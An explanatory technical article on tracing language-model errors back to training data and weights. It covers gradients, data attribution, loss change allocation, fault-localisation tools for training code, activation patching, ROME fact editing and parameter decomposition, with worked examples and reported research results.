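# Tracing neural network errors back to the data and weights that produced them

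## What does it mean to trace an error back through training?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights or parameters. A training program, rather than a programmer, sets these values by repeatedly running examples through the network and adjusting the weights slightly to bring the output closer to the desired one. So when the finished network gives a wrong answer, its developers have no faulty line of code to correct. The error comes from the weights, which are the result of everything that happened during training. Tracing an error back means finding the weights that produced the wrong answer, and then the training examples, or the mishap during training, that gave those weights their values.

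### How training changes the weights

Training scores mistakes with a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's output is on an example. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts each next token by assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Its loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was 0.5 and 4.6 if it was 0.01.

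The program then computes the gradient: for each weight, the rate at which the loss changes when that weight changes slightly. Backpropagation, an algorithm that works backward from the output layer by layer, delivers all these rates in one sweep. Where the rate is positive, raising the weight would raise the loss, so the program lowers it. The whole rule fits on one line:

w ← w − η∇L

Here w denotes the weights, ∇L is the gradient of the loss, and η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step.

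In practice, the program usually draws a mini-batch of examples, averages their gradients and updates the weights once. Each update therefore combines gradients from many examples, some of which cancel out, and only the combined gradient changes the weights.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes two language models that the Allen Institute for AI developed openly, the smaller with 7 billion weights. Each of its mini-batches held 512 sequences of 8,192 tokens, or about 4.2 million tokens per update, and its learning rate peaked at 0.0003. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), which uses saved copies of the Olmo models, lists the end of this model's first training stage as step 1,413,814. That stage therefore updated 7 billion weights about 1.4 million times, making about ten quadrillion small changes from more than 700 million sequences of text.

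Most large models are trained with AdamW, a refinement of the one-line rule. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a guide by a company that trains and hosts open models, names only two recent models that had replaced AdamW with a newer method, Kimi K2 and GLM 4.5. AdamW updates the weights using a running average of past gradients instead of the latest one alone, so a batch keeps affecting the updates for some steps after the program has processed it. It also sets each weight's step size according to how large that weight's recent gradients have been, and separately shrinks the weights a little at every step.

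From time to time the program saves a checkpoint, a copy of all the weights at that moment. Checkpoints are mainly for resuming a crashed run, but they are also the only direct record of the network partway through training.

A modern language model goes through this loop several times, on different material. Pretraining comes first and is by far the longest stage. For the smaller Olmo 3 model, it covered 5.93 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and similar text. Two shorter stages followed, the first on 100 billion tokens weighted toward mathematics, code and question answering, and the second on 50 billion tokens that included long documents. Next comes post-training, or fine-tuning in the broad sense, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. The developers train the model on sample responses (supervised fine-tuning), then on pairs of better and worse responses, and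 then by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and a scoring rule rewards some of them. Each stage starts from the previous stage's weights, so a wrong answer from the finished assistant may originate in any stage.

### Lineage

Lineage is the chain that links training examples to the weight changes they caused and to the behaviour that resulted. It is narrower than data provenance, which concerns where the data came from. A developer could know the origin of every document in a corpus and still not know which of them caused the model to learn a falsehood. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) rightly treats provenance, transparency and traceability as tightly coupled.

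Ordinary training keeps no record of how each example changed the weights. *Traceprop* (2026), which proposes a way to log this, points out that the backward pass produces a gradient for each example, which the program then discards. Only the final weights remain. The Olmo team released much more than the final weights. Their release, which they call the model flow, contains every stage, checkpoint, data point and software dependency. An outsider therefore has both the training text and the weights, but would still have to compute how far each document moved each weight.

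### Three questions that are easy to confuse

"Where did this error come from?" can mean at least three things.

1. **Which weights carry the error?** Finding the weights, neurons or layers responsible for a behaviour is localisation. It concerns the finished network and needs no training data at all.
2. **Which examples moved those weights?** This is a matter of history. A contribution record, a log of how much each example moved the weights at each step, would settle it.
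3. **Which examples does the error depend on?** This is a matter of what would have happened otherwise. The basic measure is the leave-one-out effect: train the model again without one example and see how the output changes. (Influence functions estimate that change without the retraining.)

Suppose a shop trains a chatbot on its help pages. Customers have 30 days to return goods, but the data contains twenty copies of an outdated page with a 14-day limit, and the chatbot tells people 14. Localisation might lead to a group of weights that turn questions about returns into a number of days. Those weights may also help produce correct answers about delivery times, so finding them does not show that any page was wrong. A contribution record would probably rank the first few copies of the old page near the top, because the model had not yet learned to say 14 and each copy produced a large loss.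 By the twentieth copy, the model had little left to learn from the page. If the shop deletes the first copy and retrains the model, it still says 14 because it learns the same thing from the other nineteen. The first copy therefore has a leave-one-out effect of about zero, even though it perhaps had the largest effect during training. The same is true of deleting any other single copy, although deleting all twenty would fix the error.

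An engineer might trace an error to patch the running chatbot, to reconstruct what happened, or to clean the data for the next version. These goals require different answers, and a method that provides one answer may be useless for the other goals.

Researchers distinguish fairly consistently between weights and data. *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025) separates tracing an output to the model's internal structure from tracing it to the training data. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe training data attribution, which scores training examples by their effect on a given output, as a shift of focus away from the model's internals. They also warn against using a search for text that matches the output word for word as a substitute for attribution. Such a search can show that the model may have memorised a passage, but it doesn't measure how much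 a given example influenced the behaviour, and an influential example need not share any wording with the output.

It is easy to confuse how much an example moved the weights with how much it mattered to the result. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) groups together methods that approximate leaving an example out and methods that use checkpoints to follow how examples affected the model during training. Both kinds of method give each example a score called influence. Another survey, *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, describes the definitions of influence in use as "in places orthogonal".

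A model's dependence on a training example can be defined in two ways, which differ because the order of the data matters. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that data from late in training has a larger influence on the final model. One definition compares models trained afresh on reshuffled data, with and without the example. The other keeps the actual run, including its data order, and asks how the example affected that particular model. Biderman and colleagues object that published work commonly conflates the two. The first is probably the one to use when choosing data for a future model, while the second is the relevant one when a model already in service misbehaves.

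### Where errors come from in the first place

Looking for the responsible examples presumes that some examples are responsible. Sometimes none are, and it helps to keep three origins apart.

The most obvious cause of an error is bad data, such as wrong labels, false statements or garbled text. *Introducing Gradient-Based Methods and Diagnostic Benchmarks to Trace Errors*, a doctoral dissertation from the University of California, Irvine, includes an automatic method for picking mislabelled examples out of a dataset. Most people have this kind of case in mind when they talk about tracing errors. But a defect can also affect the whole dataset. While fine-tuning SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, Hugging Face found that it ignored any persona set in the system message (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), such as an instruction to act like a pirate. A bug in the data-processing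 code had blanked the field that held those instructions in every training sample. Ranking the samples by influence would have helped little, since they all had the same defect. Fixing the bug left the benchmark scores unchanged, so the benchmarks didn't help either. The team noticed the problem only because they tried talking to the model.

A second origin is a fault in the training procedure rather than the data. Earlier in SmolLM3's training, the model was doing worse than its 1.7-billion-weight predecessor had at the same point, despite having more weights and a better mix of data. Its loss was falling normally. After about a trillion tokens, the team traced the problem to the random seeds. They had split the model's weights across pairs of processors and started both halves from the same seed, so initial values that should have been independent were correlated. They fixed the seeds and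 restarted the run.

Such faults can be far smaller and still do harm. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *OpGuard*, report an incident at ByteDance, the Chinese technology company, in a training run on about a thousand processors. After more than 3,000 steps, an alert about the size of the gradient went off. Experts spent five days rerunning the job with different settings but didn't find the cause. It was a race condition, a bug in which the result depends on the accidental timing of two operations, in one small routine that computes gradients. The bug corrupted only a few entries, and only under rare patterns of tokens. The loss first differed from that of a correct run at step 3,081, by 0.00001. The next pass through the network read the corrupted weights and spread the error to other processors, and by the time the loss had visibly diverged, most of them held wrong values. A contribution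 record could mislead in this case, because the examples that triggered the bug would appear to have moved the weights in ways that their content didn't warrant.

The remaining kind of error is wrong generalisation from good data, where every example is correct and the training procedure works, but the network still learns the wrong thing. Hugging Face observed this with reasoning, the step-by-step working that some models write out before they answer. A model whose reasoning examples were all single exchanges failed to carry the skill over to longer conversations, and an early version of SmolLM3 could hardly switch its reasoning mode on after the first turn. Training on a new set of multi-turn examples improved this dramatically. The original set could also be called bad data, but checking its examples one at a time would not have revealed the defect, because the problem was what the set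 lacked. Biderman and colleagues cite experiments in which no single training sentence was wrong, but the make-up of the text as a whole determined whether a model learned the grammatical rule or a surface shortcut.

Real errors often mix all three. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. A "Nerdy" personality setting produced only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". The cause was a reward signal in reinforcement learning, meant to encourage that personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, it tended to score answers with creature words above answers to the same problem without them. The reward applied only under the Nerdy setting, yet mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without that setting.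 Developers also reuse model outputs as fine-tuning data, which could reinforce the habit, and a search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. So a misjudged reward, a generalisation beyond the condition it was meant for, and tainted data all contributed. The evidence for the reward's role is direct. The evidence that the habit spread from the Nerdy setting to others is weaker, because OpenAI shows only that the two rates rose together and gives no controlled comparison.

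### A model small enough to check by hand

In a case like that, nobody can be certain whether a tracing method is right. A network with one weight avoids the problem. Its prediction is w·x, where w is the weight and x is the input. Its loss is ½(wx − y)², where y is the label, the answer marked correct in the training data. The gradient of the loss with respect to w is then (wx − y)x.

Training examples A and B both have x = 1 and y = 1. A third example, C, also has x = 1 but is mislabelled with y = 4 instead of y = 1. Training starts at w = 0 and takes one step on each example in turn, with a learning rate of η = 0.5.

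| Step | Example | Prediction before the step | Gradient | Weight after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A (x = 1, y = 1) | 0 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | B (x = 1, y = 1) | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | C (x = 1, y = 4) | 0.75 | −3.25 | 2.375 |

For x = 1 the trained model answers 2.375, where the right answer is 1.

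## What does a backward pass say about which weights are to blame?

In the one-weight model, the only weight carries the whole error. With two weights, the error has to be divided between them, and no division is obviously right. Deciding how much of a joint result to attribute to each part is called the credit assignment problem. Backpropagation is the usual starting point. The gradient it computes is exact, but it only measures how the error would respond to a small change in each weight, which is narrower than how much of the error that weight is to blame for.

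### Backpropagation step by step

Take a network that multiplies its input x by one weight and the result by another:

h = w₁x, f = w₂h, L = ½(f − y)²

Let w₁ = 4, w₂ = 0.5, x = 1 and the target y = 1. The forward pass gives h = 4 and f = 2, so the output is 1 too high and the loss is 0.5. The backward pass starts at the loss and applies the chain rule of calculus to one operation at a time:

1. The loss changes with f at the rate f − y = 1.
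2. Since f = w₂h, a change in w₂ moves f by h = 4 times as much. The gradient for w₂ is 1 × 4 = 4.
3. A change in h moves f by w₂ = 0.5 times as much. The rate for h is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5.
4. Since h = w₁x, the gradient for w₁ is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

The third step makes the algorithm efficient because the program computes the rate for h once and reuses it for every weight that affects h.

Most weights in a language model sit in linear layers, which multiply their input by a matrix W. At each position t in the text, the layer receives a list of numbers aₜ (the input activations) and returns zₜ = Waₜ. For a single output i, that is:

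zₜᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼaₜⱼ

The weight Wᵢⱼ affects only output i, but it does so at every position. Write gₜᵢ for the rate at which the loss changes with zₜᵢ, which the backward pass has already computed by the time it reaches this layer. The chain rule then gives:

∂L/∂Wᵢⱼ = Σₜ gₜᵢaₜⱼ, or for the whole matrix, ∂L/∂W = Σₜ gₜaₜᵀ

Each term gₜaₜᵀ is an outer product, a table containing the product of every entry of gₜ with every entry of aₜ. So a position contributes strongly to a weight's gradient only if the weight's input was active there and the loss was sensitive to its output.

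A weight's gradient is a sum over positions, so contributions can cancel. If one position contributes +1 and another contributes −1, the gradient is zero, just as it would be for a weight that neither position used. In a mini-batch the sum also runs over examples, so logging each example's gradient means saving both factors of each product before the program adds the products.

To continue backward, the program multiplies gₜ by the transpose of W, which gives the rates for the layer's inputs, and then by the slope of the activation function that produced those inputs. For ReLU, a common activation function, both the output and the slope are zero when the input is negative. Suppose a model gets an answer wrong because a neuron that should have been active stayed off. The weights that kept it off receive no gradient through it, so a weight with zero gradient can still be partly to blame for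 the error.

### Sensitivity is not responsibility

In the two-weight network, the gradient is 0.5 for w₁ and 4 for w₂, so w₂ appears eight times as responsible for the error. But two other tests don't distinguish between the weights. Setting either weight to zero drops the output to 0, which is 1 too low, and leaves the loss at 0.5. Halving either weight corrects the error completely.

The gradients differ because they measure change per unit of weight, and one unit is a quarter of w₁ but twice the whole of w₂. In a product of any number of weights, the output's gradient for each weight is f divided by that weight, so the smallest weight always has the largest gradient. The function the network computes doesn't determine the ranking either. Setting w₁ = 8 and w₂ = 0.25 leaves the function unchanged but changes the gradients to 0.25 and 8.

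The gradient is still a sound guide for training. One step with a learning rate of 0.05 takes the output from 2 to about 1.19, and nearly all of that change comes from w₂. The gradient correctly shows which weight's small adjustment helps most, but it doesn't follow that this weight caused the error.

A simple correction is to multiply each gradient by its weight. This gives 0.5 × 4 = 2 and 4 × 0.5 = 2, so the two weights tie. The error here is 1, so the loss and the output have the same gradients. Each product estimates how far the output would fall if the weight were zero, and here the estimate is exact. But the two products add up to 4, twice the output, because each weight gets credit for the entire output.

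Some methods for repairing networks combine sensitivity with a measure of contribution. *FairFLRep* (2025) describes one that starts from inputs the model classifies correctly and inputs it misclassifies. For each weight connected to the last layer, it computes the gradient of the loss and the weight's forward impact, meaning its influence on the model's decisions. It then keeps each weight for which no other weight scores higher on both measures. Considering only the last layer keeps the search small, but the method can't find faults in earlier layers.

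### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, a method from 2017, fixes the double counting. Instead of taking the gradient at one point, it averages the gradient along a straight line from a chosen baseline to the actual values. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, gives the formula for a model's inputs, and it works equally well for weights. With w⁰ as the baseline, the score of weight i is:

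Aᵢ = (wᵢ − w⁰ᵢ) × the average of ∂f/∂wᵢ along the line from w⁰ to w

For sufficiently smooth functions, the scores add up to f(w) − f(w⁰), a property called completeness. In the two-weight network with a baseline of zero, the average gradient for w₁ is 0.25, so its score is 4 × 0.25 = 1. The average gradient for w₂ is 2, so its score is 0.5 × 2 = 1. The scores now sum to the output, 2.

The equal split depends on the baseline, though. If we start instead from w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1, where the network gives the right answer, the scores become 2.25 for w₁ and −1.25 for w₂. They sum to 1, the size of the error, but by this accounting w₁ pushed the output too high and w₂ partly offset it. The scores also depend on the path. Moving w₁ first and w₂ second gives 3 and −2, which again sum to 1, because completeness guarantees the total but not how it is divided between the weights.

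In some current models, even the sum of the scores is unreliable. Nguyen attributed the outputs of a mixture-of-experts model to its input tokens. In such a model, a router sends each token to a few of many blocks of weights. With 20 steps along the line, the typical gap between the sum of the scores and the true change was 56% of that change. The gap rose to 121% with 50 steps and was still 47% with 200. The router switches blocks abruptly along the line, and the gradient doesn't reflect those jumps. Holding the router's choices fixed cut the gap at 200 steps to 17%.

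The scores were still useful. When Nguyen removed tokens in order of their scores, the ranking beat random orderings for 91% of the outputs tested, and the size of the completeness gap was a poor predictor of how well a ranking did. Completeness is perhaps best treated as a check on the arithmetic. A more practical worry is that the ranking depends on the quantity being explained. Explaining a token's log-probability instead of its raw score reordered the input tokens substantially, with a rank correlation of only 0.57 between the two orderings.

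### Dividing up the change in loss

Integrated gradients needs a baseline and a path. For a trained network, these can be the initial weights and the route the optimiser actually took from them. In *LCA*, Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019) used that route to divide every change in the loss among the weights, a method they call Loss Change Allocation. For each update, a weight's share is the change in its value times the average gradient of the loss with respect to that weight over the step. The loss is computed on the whole training set, although each update comes from a mini-batch. The shares add up to the change in loss, so a weight's change raised the loss if its share was positive and lowered it if negative.

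The averaging matters because the gradient changes so much within a single step that its starting value is a poor guide to how the step affects the loss. When Lan and colleagues used only the gradient at the start of each step, they overstated the total fall in loss by about 1,190% for a ResNet, a type of image classifier, trained on small photographs. They reduced the error to 0.03% by combining the gradients at the start, middle and end of each step in the proportions 1:4:1, and subdividing steps where necessary.

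On four small image networks, only 50% to 58% of the weights helped at a typical step. Most weights helped about half the time and hurt the other half, so there was no group of weights that helped consistently. In the ResNet, a weight reversed direction every 6.7 steps on average.

It is tempting to read this as nearly half the network learning the wrong thing, but a short calculation suggests otherwise. Suppose training used the full dataset, plain gradient descent and very small steps. Each weight would then move by −η times its gradient, and its share would be −η times the gradient squared, which is never positive. No weight could ever hurt. Positive shares must therefore come from the ways real training departs from this ideal:

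- A mini-batch's gradient differs from that of the full dataset.
- Momentum, the running average of past gradients, or an optimiser such as Adam moves weights in a direction other than the current gradient's.
- The step is long enough for the gradient to change along the way.

Lan and colleagues give much the same list. Momentum can't be the whole explanation, because only 54% of the weights helped in a network they trained without it.

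The results for whole layers are harder to dismiss as noise. Across ten runs of the ResNet, the first and last layers consistently hurt in total, while every other layer helped. Mini-batch noise should average out over a run, so Lan and colleagues suspected that the last layer was reacting too late. Their momentum setting of 0.9 meant that updates relied on information about nine steps old on average. As they lowered it for the last layer alone, that layer gradually went from hurting to helping, but its neighbours began to hurt. A layer's share evidently depends on its timing relative to the other layers, as well as on anything wrong within it.

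The first and last layers had both hurt training, but freezing them at their random initial values had different effects. With the last layer frozen, the network reached a lower loss on both training and test data. With the first layer frozen, it did no better, because the other layers helped less. In two simpler networks trained on handwritten digits, however, every layer helped.

Loss Change Allocation also takes a lot of compute, because it needs gradients over the entire training set at every step. For the smaller Olmo 3 model, one such gradient would take about as much compute as the whole first training stage. Lan and colleagues suggest estimating the gradient from a subset of the data instead.

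### Finding faults in the training program

Gradients and activations are more dependable for the coarser task of checking whether training is working at all. Software engineers call this fault localisation, although they locate a setting or a line of the training program rather than a weight. It suits faults like the duplicated random seeds in SmolLM3, but it does not help with a single wrong label. The mislabelled example C, for instance, produced exactly the gradient that a label of 4 should produce.

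*DeepLocalize* (Wardat, Le and Rajan, 2021) inserts probes into training programs written with the Keras library. The probes record the loss, the accuracy, the gradients, the weight updates, and each layer's output before and after its activation function. The tool checks these for warning signs such as invalid numbers, a rising loss, or weights whose mean and spread stop changing. On 40 faulty programs from Stack Overflow and GitHub, it detected 34 faults and localised 21. The best of Keras's built-in checks detected 32 and localised none.

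Locating a fault does not always identify its cause. In one example, the programmer had chosen the wrong loss function and left out two activation functions. DeepLocalize reported only a problem in the backward phase of the second layer, so the programmer would have had to work out the rest. Its successor, DeepDiagnosis, detects more symptoms and suggests fixes for many of them.

*An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning* (Humbatova, Kim and colleagues, 2024) compared DeepDiagnosis with three other tools on 22 faulty programs, 13 with injected faults and 9 with real ones. *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2025) then tested GPT-4, a language model now several generations old, on the same programs. Recall is the share of known faults that a tool named.

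| Tool | What it examines | Recall against the known fix | Recall with alternative fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDiagnosis | Symptoms during training | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| UMLAUT | Symptoms during training and program settings | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Neuralint | Program structure, without training | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| DeepFD | Statistics from 20 training runs, fed to trained classifiers | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4 | The program itself | 0.84 | 0.91 |

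The last column comes from a search for other repairs. Humbatova and colleagues changed one setting at a time, retrained, and kept every version that did at least as well as the known fix. They found an average of 69 alternatives per injected fault and 28 per real one. A faulty program, like the two-weight network, can often be fixed in several places, so scoring a tool against a single "true" location understates what it can do.

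GPT-4 came out ahead even though it used no gradients. Its score is somewhat inflated, because it offered five to ten suggestions per program and only 39% of the fault types it named matched the known fix. Its recall on the real faults was 0.62, but those faults came from public posts, so some of the answers may have been in its training data. Even so, for common mistakes, reading the code appears to work better than monitoring the training run.

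Tools that learn from past training runs have a more serious weakness. *Evaluation-Strategy Gap in Fault Diagnosis of Deep Learning Programs* (Jahan, 2026) tested DeepFD and a newer tool, DEFault, on runs from 38 programs with injected faults. When the training data included other runs of the same program, both tools identified the type of fault with an accuracy above 0.65. On programs that were not in the training data, accuracy fell to 0.32, compared with 0.25 for guessing among the four types. The tools had largely learned to recognise the program instead of the fault. DeepDiagnosis, which uses fixed rules, was no better at telling faults apart, because its rules fired on every faulty run regardless of the fault.

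One signal, curvature, did carry over to new programs. Curvature is how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move, and measuring it improved the detection of runs whose loss exploded. In Jahan's data, 96% of those explosions happened in the first pass through the training data, so a check at the start of training would catch most of them.

Some faults in transformers, the architecture behind current language models, leave the loss looking normal. *Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures* (Jahan, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) describes one from a Hugging Face library. A speed optimization merged three layers into one but left the old layers in place. Fine-tuning then adjusted the old layers, which no longer affected the output. Training finished without an error, but the model's behaviour stayed the same.

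Their tool, DEFault++, measures each component of the transformer separately and uses a map of how faults spread between components. Its detection score (F1, which combines precision and recall) was 0.83 to 0.91 on injected faults, compared with 0.28 to 0.70 for four older tools. In a study with 21 developers, it raised the share of correct repairs from 57% to 83%. It did less well on real faults, detecting 8 of the 11 that Jahan and colleagues reproduced and finding the root cause of 4.

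Some faults are visible before training begins. *torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026) presents 18 checks that need only a model and one batch of data. One verifies that every trainable weight receives a gradient, and another that one example's output doesn't depend on the other examples in the batch. On 191 models from families not used in its development, the tool caught 78% of injected silent bugs, compared with 48% for a training monitor. It also found a real bug in a published image model, whose predictions for one picture changed with the other pictures in the batch.

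But most real silent bugs lie outside the model's own code. Gwardys examined two collections of them and judged that tests done before training could catch only 3 of 28 in one and 3 of 18 in the other. Among the tools Gwardys cites, TrainCheck did best on real silent errors, catching 18 of 20 within one training step. It learns from correct training runs which relationships should always hold, then checks a new run against them, so it needs a training program already known to work.

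## Can an error be pinned to particular weights in a trained model?

A training program with no bugs can still produce a model that gets a fact wrong. To locate such an error, researchers run the trained model, change something inside it and see whether the answer changes. These experiments are good at showing that some part of the network matters to an answer, but much worse at showing that one set of weights is solely responsible. For many answers, there may be no such set.

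Most of this work concerns transformers, which are stacks of layers with two blocks each. The attention block moves information between token positions, while the multilayer perceptron (MLP) block processes each position separately. Both add their output to a running total called the residual stream, which all later layers take as input.

### Patching activations

Activation patching, also known as causal tracing, copies an activation from one run of a model into another. For example, a decent language model completes the prompt "Emmanuel Macron is the President of" with "France". The probabilities below are invented, but the procedure is the usual one.

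1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and the program saves every activation. "France" gets a probability of 0.90.
2. In the corrupted run, the program spoils the name, either by adding random noise to the numbers that represent its tokens or by putting in a different name. "France" drops to 0.05.
3. In the restored run, the program repeats the corrupted run but overwrites one activation, at one layer and one token position, with the value from the clean run. Everything downstream then recomputes. "France" climbs to 0.56.
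4. The recovery is the share of the drop that the restoration reversed: (0.56 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.6.

Repeating the last two steps for every layer and position maps where information about Macron passes on its way to the answer. An engineer tracing an error would instead measure the probability of the wrong answer, such as "14" days in the case of the shop's chatbot.

The recovery score is assigned to an activation, so linking it to particular weights takes another step. The residual stream after layer 20 contains everything that the first 20 layers added, so the score from restoring all of it may reflect computation in any of those layers, not just layer 20. Restoring only what one MLP block adds is more specific, but that block may just be reformatting information that an earlier block retrieved.

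Patching is also slow, because each activation needs its own run. GPT-2 XL, an old model with 1.5 billion weights, has 48 layers with 6,400 neurons in each MLP block. Patching every neuron at every position of a ten-token prompt would take about three million runs. Attribution patching replaces them with an estimate from the gradient:

estimated effect = (a_clean − a_corrupted) × ∂m/∂a

Here a is the activation, m is the measured output (such as the probability of "France"), and the gradient is computed on the corrupted run. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate all three million effects.

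The estimate assumes that the output changes along a straight line between the two values of the activation, so it fails where the output curves sharply. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) mentions one common trouble spot, the softmax function that attention uses to turn scores into shares. With only two positions to attend to, the share that goes to one of them depends on the difference s between their scores. Suppose s is −6 in the corrupted run and 2 in the clean run. Restoring the clean value raises the share from 0.002 to 0.88, but the curve is so flat at −6 that the gradient predicts an increase of only 0.02. Attribution patching would therefore give a low score to an activation that matters a great deal. The estimate can also be too large. If s goes from 0 to 8, the predicted increase is 2, although a share cannot exceed 1, and the true increase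 is 0.5.

Averaging the gradient at several points along the path, as integrated gradients does, reduces both errors. It takes less compute to shortlist activations by attribution patching and then actually patch only those. This corrects overestimates but doesn't recover activations that were wrongly left off the shortlist.

### Finding a fact and editing it

The best-known attempt to go from activations to weights is *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). Meng and colleagues applied causal tracing to factual prompts and found that the MLP blocks in the middle layers were decisive at the last token of the subject (the end of "Emmanuel Macron", for example). They concluded that those blocks store the facts. To test this, they built an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) and tried rewriting facts at various layers and tokens.

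ROME treats a weight matrix W as a lookup table that takes an input k, the key, and returns Wk, the value. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), which applied the method to a different architecture, illustrates it with the Macron prompt and the false answer "England". The key k* is the input that the subject's name produces at the second weight matrix of an MLP block. ROME searches for a value v* that would lead the model to answer "England", then adds a matrix Δ to W so that (W + Δ)k* ≈ v*. The simplest choice is:

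Δ = (v* − Wk*)k*ᵀ / (k*ᵀk*)

Multiplying this by k* gives v* − Wk*, the change needed. The value for any other key k changes by the same vector, multiplied by k*ᵀk / k*ᵀk*. A key at right angles to k* therefore keeps its old value, but a similar key gets part of the edit, so changing a fact about Macron can also affect answers about other politicians. ROME reduces this side effect by adjusting the formula to the keys that the matrix usually receives.

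The edits worked best at the locations the tracing had identified. They were most successful at the last subject token, and in GPT-2 XL they carried over best to rephrased prompts when Meng and colleagues made them at the 18th of the 48 layers. Ordinary fine-tuning of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, produced the new answer every time but also made nearly 90% of the answers about neighbouring subjects wrong. ROME's edits, by contrast, carried over to rephrasings and left neighbouring facts mostly unchanged. A later paper, *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024), fits the same pattern. It reports higher tracing scores for the first MLP block than for the second in a toy transformer with two layers.

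Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, then checked whether tracing and editing results matched for individual facts. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, the fact should be easiest to edit at the layer it traces to, even when that layer is unusual. But the tracing result for a fact was almost no help in predicting which layer was best to edit, and edits often succeeded at layers where the tracing effect was weak.

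Both results can be true, partly because they concern different comparisons. Meng and colleagues averaged over many facts and found that both tracing and editing gave the strongest results in the middle layers. Hase and colleagues asked whether the tracing and editing results varied together from fact to fact, which averages can't show.

The more important reason is that layers add to a shared total. Suppose layer 17 adds 3 to some quantity, layer 5 adds nothing, and the correct total is 1. Patching would identify layer 17 as the source of the excess. An edit can still correct the answer by making layer 5 add −2. This compensates for the fault without removing it, and on a prompt that triggers the change in layer 5 but not the fault in layer 17, the total is 2 too low. ROME is well suited to finding such compensations because it searches for whatever value at the chosen layer gives the desired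 output. A successful edit therefore shows that the layer can control the answer, but it is weak evidence that the answer was in that layer before the edit.

*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) also casts some doubt on whether ROME edits facts at all. It reports that many factual prompts do not produce the tracing pattern that Meng and colleagues described. It also tests whether an edit extends to what the new fact implies. An edit that makes Rome the capital of Canada should still hold when the sentence is reversed, and an edit that makes a lawyer the person to see about a toothache should also hold for "attorney". In GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2 7B, ROME scored much lower on these tests of symmetry and synonyms than on the edited sentence itself, so the edits had changed associations between particular tokens.

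Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, find that language models recall facts through several paths at once, and that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. If they are right, a layer with a high tracing score may be only part of one path. This would explain why edits work at so many locations, since an edit can target other points on that path or other paths.

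### Splitting the weights into components

Layers are a convenient unit for such experiments, but training doesn't necessarily give each layer a single job. Researchers use parameter decomposition to look for better units, splitting the weights into pieces so that any given input needs only a few of them. Bushnaq and colleagues were the first to apply it to a full language model, a small one with four layers and 67 million weights, about a hundredth as many as the smaller Olmo 3 has.

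Their method, called VPD, writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices:

W ≈ Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ

Each term in the sum is called a subcomponent and has the same rank-one form as a ROME edit. It responds to one pattern in its input (V_c) and writes one pattern to its output (U_c). There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, and a leftover term makes up any difference between their sum and the original matrix.

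A second network estimates each subcomponent's causal importance, g, which is how necessary it is at each token on a scale from 0 to 1. The program then multiplies each subcomponent by a factor m between g and 1 and compares the output with the original model's. A subcomponent with g = 1 stays unchanged, while one with g = 0 can shrink by any amount or disappear, and the output should barely change. Training lowers the importances while keeping the outputs close, so only the subcomponents that the model needs should end up with high values.

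The factors are free to vary because removing all the supposedly unneeded subcomponents together is too easy a test. Suppose one subcomponent adds 3 to the output and another subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, so they look irrelevant, but removing only one makes the output wrong by 3. VPD therefore samples the factors at random and also searches for the combination that does the most damage. This adversarial search is the main difference from the group's earlier method.

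VPD split 24 weight matrices into 38,912 possible subcomponents, of which 9,972 had any effect. On average, a token needed 205 of those 9,972, or 2.1%. The next table shows how well the subcomponents reproduce the original model. Its last column gives the share of the total training compute the original model had used when it reached the same loss.

| Subcomponents in use | Loss | Training compute recovered |
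|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All of them, without the leftover term | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unneeded ones shrunk at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The original model, whose loss is 2.71, had already reached 2.94 after about an eighth of its training, so the 205 pieces account for much of what the model does but miss a good deal of what it learned later. The decomposition also fails under a sustained adversarial search for harmful factors. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the damage as KL divergence, which is zero when two models give identical probabilities. Twenty steps of searching produced a divergence of 0.83 and 160 steps produced 25, compared with about 67 for wiping out every weight matrix. They argue that complete robustness would not necessarily be desirable, but damage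 this large suggests that the decomposition may be missing mechanisms.

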